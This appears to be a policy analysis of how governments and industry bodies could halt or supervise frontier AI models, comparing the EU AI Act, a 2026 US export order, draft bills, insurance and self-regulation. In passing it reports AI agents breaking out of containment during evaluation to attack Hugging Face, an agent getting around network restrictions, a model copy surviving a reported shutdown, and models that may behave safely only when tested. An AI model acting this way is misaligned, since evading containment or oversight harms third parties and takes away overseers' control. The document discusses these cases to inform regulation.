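A regulator could intervene while a developer trains a model, while employees use it internally, when the developer releases it or after customers have started to rely on it. If the regulator can act only from release, the developer may already have used the model for months and may have built a more capable successor with its help. A power over releases also doesn't cover models that are only used internally. OpenAI, for example, did not plan to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

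Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an order can no longer work, because nobody can recall the copies people download. A law could require developers to give notice, perhaps 30 days, before they publish the weights of their most capable models. The notice period would also delay harmless releases, including models that defenders need. Hugging Face needed such models in July.

Regulators can act earliest during training, but at that point they know least about what the model will be able to do. Internal deployment is probably the most useful stage to cover, because the model is ready to test and few people depend on it yet.

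### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then tell the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

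The Act describes these measures as requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also settle a case by accepting binding commitments. Developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts, but a decision normally stays in force while the case continues.

These powers apply only to models on the EU market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and its preamble excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) likewise concludes that tools built only for internal use remain largely outside formal rules. The Commission would therefore have struggled to restrict OpenAI's research model before the attack on Hugging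 Face.

None of the well-known halts of 2026 came from the Commission. This is weak evidence of how it will use its powers, because they were four months old in early December and it can begin an inquiry without announcing it.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the American government used an export law to stop two AI models. Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against hacking, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply (Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*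 (2026)). The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The US Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence and takes effect without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies this case as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

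The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, later claimed that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow gap that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities the government already knew about and other public models could also reveal. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

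The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited a regulation on military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, although the order applied to all foreigners. Commerce also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

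Neither provision settles whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the export rules, an American company that gives controlled technology to a foreigner is exporting it, even inside the United States. But a person who sends Fable a question never receives its weights or code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. The Harvard analysis finds this unconvincing because the rules do not treat potential access to a technology as a release. Rozenshtein considers the department's authority at least plausible, since some answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might be controlled information.

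Four members of Congress from both parties asked Commerce for its legal authority, technical evaluation and criteria for restricting models (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026)). The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again (Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Commerce withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity (The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*).

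The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this kind of action "presidential regulation". They criticise it, in Ramzanali and Lenhart's summary, as less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or ordinary agency rules. The June order fits this description. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)). The administration also persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 without a formal order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

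The case for the order is that a serious danger may not leave time for consultation. If Sacks' account is right, the government needed to act within days. But it could have published its reasons afterwards, or treated other models with similar abilities the same way. Rozenshtein notes that it reportedly had no plans to do so.

### Choosing a trigger

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires or allows an authority to act. The June order had no published trigger. On 2 June President Trump had given officials 60 days to develop a test of AI models' cyber abilities and a threshold for "covered frontier models". According to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), it is almost certain that neither was ready ten days later.

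Anthropic proposed a draft federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October, that would let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

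Suppose a hypothetical model has a 10% chance of causing $5 billion of damage within a year. The possible loss is five times the bill's threshold, but the expected loss of $500 million is only half the threshold. A judge would also have to decide whether the risk is imminent. If the danger is the same every day, the chance of harm in the next 30 days is only about 0.9%.

| Trigger | Reading that permits action | Reading that does not |
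|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | The threshold refers to the possible loss of $5 billion, which could happen at any time | The threshold refers to the expected loss of $500 million, or harm must be likely soon |
| EU AI Act | An evaluation supports the estimate, and the harm could spread across the EU | The estimate is a guess, or the harm would occur elsewhere |
| June export controls | A foreign military-intelligence service could use the model | The danger is an accident with no link to foreign users |
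| A ban on "unacceptable" risk | The regulator considers a 10% chance too high | The regulator thinks the benefits justify it |

Whether a harm counts can also depend on its cause. If thousands of banks relied on the same model and it led them all to sell at once, the loss would not come from any of the three dangers in Anthropic's draft. California's definition of catastrophic risk, which the draft resembles, counts only single incidents, so it would exclude a thousand frauds of $5 million each.

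A law could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating a probability, a period and a size, such as a 5% chance that an incident costing more than $1 billion will occur within 12 months. The model in the example would meet that trigger. But nobody could measure the risk so exactly, and evaluators might put the chance anywhere between 1% and 30%. The law would then need to specify whether the regulator should use the middle of the range or one end, as it would for a time horizon.

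### The burden of proof and the person who decides

Frances Kelsey could hold up thalidomide because its maker had to show that the drug was safe. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would instead have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that a model was dangerous. No other federal agency or official could suspend the model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

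In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

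This omission could change the result. Suppose the model in the example earns $10 billion a year and the developer needs 90 days to remove the danger. A complete halt would cost about $2.5 billion in revenue and prevent an expected $500 million of damage over the following year. A judge who weighed both amounts might still refuse the order, although the lost revenue is larger than the loss to society because customers can switch to another model. If the danger comes from one function that earns 5% of the revenue, turning off only that function would cost about $125 million and prevent the same damage. A regulator therefore needs the power to impose partial restrictions as well as complete halts.

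The bill would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin believes it could make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

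Anthropic replied that its draft reflected a policy framework it had published in June and would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments". Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). He suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other complaints.

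The developer usually holds the evidence about an opaque system, so placing the whole burden of proof on the government is hard to justify. A better rule would let a regulator impose a short-term order on reasonable suspicion and require stronger proof for a longer one. If the developer withheld relevant records, the regulator could assume they were unfavourable.

An agency can decide faster than a court, but it may be more exposed to political pressure. American law already has compromises between the two. The SEC can suspend trading in a share for up to 10 business days without asking a judge. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. An AI regulator could have a similar power to stop a model for two weeks but need a court's approval for any extension.

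An expiry date also makes appeals more useful, because the government has to present evidence to renew the order. The June order had no end date, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under the Act from most of the usual court review. Anthropic got its models back through negotiation.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei proposed stronger powers on 30 November than his company's draft bill contained. His essay sets out five principles for a law covering frontier developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News describe them in detail:

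- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.
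- Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could extend the wait.
- An agency could block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The essay gives no values for those levels of ability. It also differs from the leaked draft in proposing that federal law leave states free to set stricter rules in most areas.

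The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Anthropic is trying a much shorter waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use the model to research greater capabilities, but can use it for safety and security work.

METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and 78 days investigating the company's research speed. A 60-day wait would leave enough time for the first but not the second, which would need a 90-day wait. Fourteen days would be too short for either, but may still be enough to find an obvious fault, especially if evaluators prepare their tests beforehand.

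The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in waiting periods. The agents broke out while OpenAI was evaluating its research model. Evaluation is safety work that could continue during a wait, so a waiting rule also needs containment requirements.

Developers could also split a large improvement into small ones. If the wait applied only to models at least 50% better than the last one on some index, five successive 10% improvements would make a model 61% better without triggering the wait. The law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

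| | Stage | Trigger | Who must prove what | Who decides | Length and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models on the EU market | Breach of the Act, or a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | Commission must support its concern with an evaluation | European Commission | No fixed length; appeal to EU courts |
| US export controls, June 2026 | Access by foreigners, including staff | None published | Commerce gave no evidence in its letter | Commerce Secretary | No end date, 18 days in practice; little court review |
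| Anthropic's draft bill | Release and use | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Commerce must prove the risk | Federal judge | Appeal to a higher court |
| Amodei's principles | Training, internal use and release | Unacceptable risk, or ability without matching safeguards | Not specified | A qualified agency | 60 to 90 days for the waiting period, which the agency could extend |

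### Buffers set in advance

All of these powers except the waiting period require someone to decide that a particular model is dangerous enough to stop. Banking regulators also use requirements that rise automatically with risk. Under Basel III, the international rules agreed after the 2008 financial crisis, banks need more capital (money that can absorb losses) when they hold riskier assets, and regulators can raise the requirement when lending grows quickly. Mehta proposes a similar system for frontier developers' internal models.

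The main measure is effective compute-at-risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computation used to train the model. A and R are each scored from 0 to 1. A measures how freely the model can act compared with the most autonomous system in the industry, and R measures how many users and other systems it can affect compared with the most widely used model.

A hypothetical model has 10²⁶ training operations, an A of 0.8 and an R of 0.01 because only a small team uses it. Its score is 8 × 10²³. If the company connects the model to many of its products and R rises to 0.5, the score rises 50-fold, to 4 × 10²⁵. The company would then automatically have to adopt more safeguards, such as isolation from outside networks, fewer tools, slower deployment and more independent audits, and the regulator would not have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

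A second measure counts the hours that people have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Mehta counts hours in full for testers with access to the model's weights, multiplies them by 0.2 for testers who can only query the model, and discounts hours from testers who are not independent. Suppose a company's own staff test for 1,000 hours with full access, discounted to 300 because their independence factor is 0.3. Independent testers add 500 hours of queries, which count as 100. The total is 400 weighted hours instead of 1,500. A low total means more uncertainty and therefore larger buffers.

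A third score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations. Evaluation awareness could inflate this score, because a model that recognises a test may be consistently safe only during that test.

Mehta would also tighten requirements across the industry when AI abilities rise quickly and relax them when progress slows. An official index would guide the regulator, which would have to explain its decisions publicly. If a test result crossed a threshold announced in advance, controls would tighten at once.

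The first measure would have worked badly for OpenAI's research model. Few employees used it and OpenAI believed it was isolated, so R would have been close to zero until the agents broke out. Mehta anticipates part of this problem and sets a small minimum for R in highly capable models, but that minimum might have been too low. Because A is measured against the rest of the industry, it would stay the same if every developer gave its agents much more freedom at the same time, even though the danger had grown.

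Companies could also choose favourable inputs, as banks have done. Basel's revised rules limit this by requiring a bank's own figure for its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the standard figure. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables for AI and publishing both the company's score and the standard one. Mehta acknowledges that such numbers could create false assurance, and reports no experiments. A pilot could begin with buffers that would do little harm if the scores proved wrong, such as extra audits.

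### What a pause involves

The voluntary pauses of 2026 show that stopping a model completely can be difficult. In July, OpenAI found a version of its research model still running six days after staff had reported that all versions were shut down. A regulator that orders a halt therefore needs a list of the copies in use and a way to check that they have stopped.

It also needs to know what must change before work resumes. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July after repairing the compromised software service, but without understanding the failure. Agents were back on the internet by the next day.

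OpenAI's later pauses were longer. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). In September, after another agent got around its network restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press (September 2026) reported that OpenAI would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI set this condition itself and would also decide when it was met.

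Without an incident to prompt it, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company has also postponed the general release of some frontier models until it can better detect misuse.

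Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He still opposes a complete pause in AI development, partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead. Such close competition is a good reason to apply delays to all frontier developers by law, since a company that pauses alone may lose ground to a less careful rival.

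When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, Boeing could not decide for itself when the aircraft was safe to fly again. The FAA allowed it to return in November 2020, after approving redesigned software and new pilot training. A regulator could halt an AI model on similar terms, though twenty months would be an extremely long halt for a model.

### Powers that stay unused and powers used arbitrarily

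A power with a very high threshold may never be used. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents developers had disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The draft bill's power might still have been useful, since a judge could act on a risk before any harm occurred. But Commerce would have needed convincing evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and it had no such evidence about OpenAI's research model before the Hugging Face attack.

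Arbitrary use of these powers causes different damage. The June order cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. Rozenshtein warns that a ban on foreign employees could also exclude the researchers needed to fix a fault. Several European politicians responded to the order by calling for AI systems that Washington could not switch off, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic*. Developers may also become less willing to share test results if they think officials will use them selectively. Anthropic had particular reason to worry, because the Pentagon had banned the company in February and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order.

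Fear of arbitrary use can lead drafters to restrict a power so tightly that regulators can't use it. Hashim thinks Anthropic's bill limited the government so heavily because the company wanted protection from an administration that had targeted it. Its concern was reasonable, but a law can restrain the government without making regulators wait until catastrophe is nearly certain. Mehta suggests court review, limits on how officials may use the information they collect, and expiry dates, so that the regulator's powers lapse unless legislators renew them.

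When a model could do irreversible harm, having no usable power to intervene is more dangerous than sometimes intervening by mistake, as long as orders are short and officials have to justify them. A mistaken two-week order wastes money and damages trust, but the developer can switch the model back on. The regulator should publish its reasons, with sensitive details removed, and apply the same criteria to every model with similar abilities. It should also use its smaller powers regularly, such as requiring another test or removing one tool from an agent, so that officials and developers have practised the procedure before they need to stop a whole model.

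## Building a regulator with the skill and independence to act

The power to halt a model is of little use to officials who can't recognise a dangerous one or expect to lose their jobs for stopping it. Government agencies, industry bodies, private certifiers and insurers could all supervise frontier developers, and in September 2026 six American companies promised to supervise themselves. A legislature choosing among these options should ask who pays the supervisor, where its staff come from, what it can force a company to do and who can overrule it.

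### Public agencies and their resources

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and relies on the Commission's powers over developers. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, but some worked on research funding and general AI policy.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no such powers, had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but well below what frontier developers pay leading researchers.

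The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department that also tests models under voluntary agreements. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024, when OpenAI alone had revenue of about $3.7 billion. METR's donors pledged about $70 million in six months of 2026.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its head resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and that the administration had already replaced its original choice because he once worked for Anthropic. A government that rejects everyone who has worked for a frontier developer rules out many of the people who understand these models best. It could instead require new officials to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their former employer.

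The FDA shows what an agency needs before it can approve or reject products. Carpenter lists the conditions that make the FDA's approval system workable for medicines, and frontier AI meets only some of them.

| What the regulator needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A product it can identify | A molecule | Models that developers keep updating and others can adapt |
| A company it can hold responsible | The company that applies for approval | A few developers, but potentially many more if adaptation becomes cheap |
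| A list of likely harms | Mostly known, such as liver damage | Many harms that have never happened |
| A view of development and tests | Companies register their trials | Mainly what developers choose or have to report |
| A manageable number of companies | Yes | Yes, for now |

Regulation itself creates some of these conditions. Carpenter estimates that medicine took a century or more to build its list of likely harms. Regulated companies also set up compliance departments, which produce records and explain the business to officials, so a company becomes easier to observe once it has a regulator. An AI agency could therefore start with reporting and testing and take on approval later.

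Carpenter also shows how many people close supervision can take, citing labour statistics that count more than 60,000 bank examiners in the United States in 2022, including some who work for private firms. An AI agency could be far smaller because it would have so few companies to watch. If it stationed 20 examiners at each of eight developers and employed 140 other people to run tests, read incident reports and handle legal cases, it would have 300 staff. At an invented cost of $500,000 per person, they would cost $150 million a year. If the developers split the bill equally, each would pay about $19 million, which is less than 4% of revenue for a company that has just passed California's $500 million threshold. Computing power for large tests would cost extra.

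Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would also protect competition and personal data, because frontier developers depend on cloud and data markets with the same regulatory gaps. Amodei has suggested a narrower agency, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares to the FAA because it could block model releases from its first day. A broad agency would suit the problem of banks all relying on one model, but it would face more opposition and take longer to set up.

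### FINRA and the plan for an AI counterpart

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public agency. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a not-for-profit company, does this for American stockbrokers. It is registered with the SEC under a system that Congress expanded in 1938 (FINRA, House testimony, 2023). It has more than 3,200 member firms (Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, in *Advancing FINRA's Mission with AI*). Most brokers that deal with the public have to join, so expulsion can put a firm out of business.

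FINRA normally has to submit new rules to the SEC, which asks for public comments and decides whether to approve them. FINRA's staff inspect member firms and bring cases before its own hearing panels, which can fine or expel a member. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA (GAO, *Securities Regulation*, 2024). According to the Cato Institute (2026), Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975 after gaps appeared in the earlier, looser system of self-regulation.

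In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, one of the companies the body would regulate. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would define frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks and update its tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

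Kahn reports that Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan under which the SEC would oversee the new body. Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of 2026 (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)), but in early December it was still a proposal.

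A former head of enforcement at FINRA thinks its fines are so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, which may benefit from criticism of brokers, but it used public records that others can check. In response to a review of its enforcement, FINRA (2026) argued that good self-regulation deals with risks before punishment becomes necessary, so a low number of penalties could reflect either weak enforcement or successful prevention.

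Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts self-regulation only as a small part of a system of public rules. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC behind it, and expects an AI self-regulator without such an agency behind it to be weaker. Ramzanali and Lenhart, who quote both, add that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress as well as its own standards. The lack of a comparable federal law for frontier AI is the strongest objection to the proposal, and Congress could answer it by passing one first.

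FINRA also has 3,200 member brokers, so it can ignore one that threatens to leave, but an AI body with six members might lose a sixth of its budget. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes giving every member a board seat alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. With six members, the board would need at least seven independent directors to outvote the industry. Competitors that agree on safety rules may also break antitrust law, which *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats as the main legal limit on this kind of self-regulation.

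Hassabis's plan focuses on release, so it would not have required a review of the research model that attacked Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio objects that the plan would start as voluntary, and wants a precise timetable for making it mandatory. The plan also raises a constitutional problem. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Courts have not gone that far, but in 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body that had to wait for such a review could not stop a dangerous model quickly, so the public agency should hold the emergency power.

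### Certifiers that compete for developers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a single government regulator could adapt fast enough. He would let the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits by people harmed when customers misuse their models. For example, a fraud victim could sue the customer who used the model to commit the fraud, but not the model's developer.

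Developers would join only if they feared such lawsuits, so the offer is worth little where courts are unlikely to hold them responsible for misuse. The protection would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because no customer was misusing the model. A certifier could still examine the company's internal testing, since Ball wants certification to cover the whole company.

Competition lets certifiers try different methods, but it also rewards leniency. Before 2008, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave their highest grade to many that later failed. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient. Those safeguards would have to be strong, because a victim who loses the right to sue gets no compensation even if the certifier was careless.

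### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurers can act as regulators when they inspect customers and charge careful ones less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer with assets of $20 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. A safeguard costing $300 million a year would halve that risk, preventing an expected $500 million of damage a year. But the developer can't lose more than its $20 billion, so the safeguard would save it only an expected $100 million a year, less than the safeguard costs.

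If a law makes the developer insure the full $100 billion, a fair premium is $1 billion a year without the safeguard and $500 million with it. The developer now saves $500 million in premiums by spending $300 million on the safeguard. This incentive works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is effective. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, the developer has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard.

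*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers. Customers already punish companies for many ordinary faults by leaving. Insurers have also failed as regulators, by underpricing risks to win business or by encouraging customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout therefore wants a law that requires a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The law would bar developers from meeting the requirement with an insurer they own alone.

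*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) describes how such a mutual would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Members would have a reason to watch one another because they would share the losses. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a commercial interest in AI insurance.

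If six AI developers formed a mutual insurer and shared a $100 billion loss equally, each would owe almost $17 billion, which some might not have. The mutual would therefore need to limit its cover or have the government promise to pay the rest, as with terrorism insurance. It would also have to set premiums without any history of claims. American nuclear operators have combined mutual insurance with inspections of one another's plants since around 1980, but they also answer to a public regulator that can shut down their reactors. An AI mutual would need a regulator with similar power, because an insurer can't stop a model by cancelling a policy unless the law forbids uninsured development.

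### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four commitments. Each company must:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways
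- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them too
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed

The Accord covers training, which many laws leave out, and its first commitment describes the Hugging Face attack quite well. But none of its four commitments requires a company to publish an audit, send it to the government or stop using a model that fails, and the Accord has no penalties. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the Accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

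In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. At its first meeting it adopted a charter and commissioned a study of cyber, biological and control risks, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, one of its vice chairs, also heads the FTC, which is investigating several leading AI companies (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)). The FTC might be able to treat a broken promise under the Accord as a deceptive practice, as it has done with privacy promises.

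The companies met officials again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then. An auditor hired on 31 December could therefore spend a month without agreed minimum standards to check against. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, which may add to their antitrust problems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

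The Accord can still serve as a trial. If the auditors find serious faults and the companies fix them, legislators will know more about what an audit law should require, but only if someone publishes the results.

| Body | Who pays | Who staffs it | What it can compel | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | EU budget | Officials and technical specialists | Documents, access and restrictions, backed by fines | Commission leaders and EU courts |
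| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Officials, including many researchers | Nothing by law | Ministers |
| CAISI | US government | Commerce Department staff | Nothing by law | Commerce Secretary and the White House |
| FINRA | Member firms | Its own employees | Records, fines and expulsion | SEC and federal courts |
| Hassabis's body | Mostly industry | Its own technical experts | Nothing at first, later tests before release | Not specified in detail |
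| Ball's certifiers | Not settled by the basic bargain | Private experts | Conditions of certification | The government that authorises them |
| Mutual insurer | Insured developers | Insurance and AI specialists | Conditions of cover | Its members and insurance regulators |
| White House Accord | Each company | Company teams and hired auditors | Nothing by law | Each company's management |

### Guarding against regulatory capture

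Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the regulator that oversees it. This can happen without bribery if officials depend on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or hear from them far more often than from anyone else. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, so a formal body would bring at least some of that influence into the open. This is true only if the body publishes its rules, votes and conflicts of interest.

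Better pay makes officials less dependent on a future job in industry. Congress already lets the SEC and the banking agencies pay more than the ordinary federal scale, and it could do the same for AI evaluators. Matching the largest offers from developers would be too expensive, but interesting work and access to several companies' models can also attract people to an agency.

A cooling-off period stops officials from moving straight to a company they supervised. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they examined. A similar rule would suit frontier AI because much of an evaluator's inside knowledge goes out of date within a year. A five-year ban might keep good people from joining the agency.

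An agency should also publish its reasons for leaving a company alone, because a captured regulator usually does too little. SLCG was able to challenge FINRA over its unused "restricted" label because brokers' disciplinary histories were public. An AI regulator could publish a similar record of which models it tested, what it found and what the developer changed.

The rules for funding a regulator matter as much as the amount. If companies pay a levy fixed by a formula in the law, they can't punish the regulator by withholding it. The FDA's fee programme is less secure, because Congress must renew it every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms with drug companies before each renewal.

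Politicians can steer a regulator too, and government funding makes that easier. CAISI's changes of leadership and the June order against Anthropic suggest that an AI agency needs some independence from the White House. Fixed terms for its leaders would help but would not fully protect it. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners before their terms ended.

### Correcting a rule that proves wrong

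Even a skilled and independent agency will inherit some rules that turn out to be mistaken. A review clause requires someone to examine a rule by a certain date, while a sunset clause ends the rule on that date unless the legislature renews it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion article, supports a five-year limit for an AI self-regulator.

Five years is too long for technical details such as compute thresholds, which go out of date much faster. A legislature can state the purpose of a threshold in law and let an agency change the number, as EU law does. The law should set limits on each change and require the agency to publish its evidence. American legislators also have to grant this power explicitly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

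Agencies tend to defend their own rules, so someone else should carry out the larger reviews. The reviewer would need to know how many reports the rule produced, how many real problems those reports revealed, how many models the rule delayed and how much compliance cost. The agency has to collect these figures from the first day because they are hard to reconstruct five years later.

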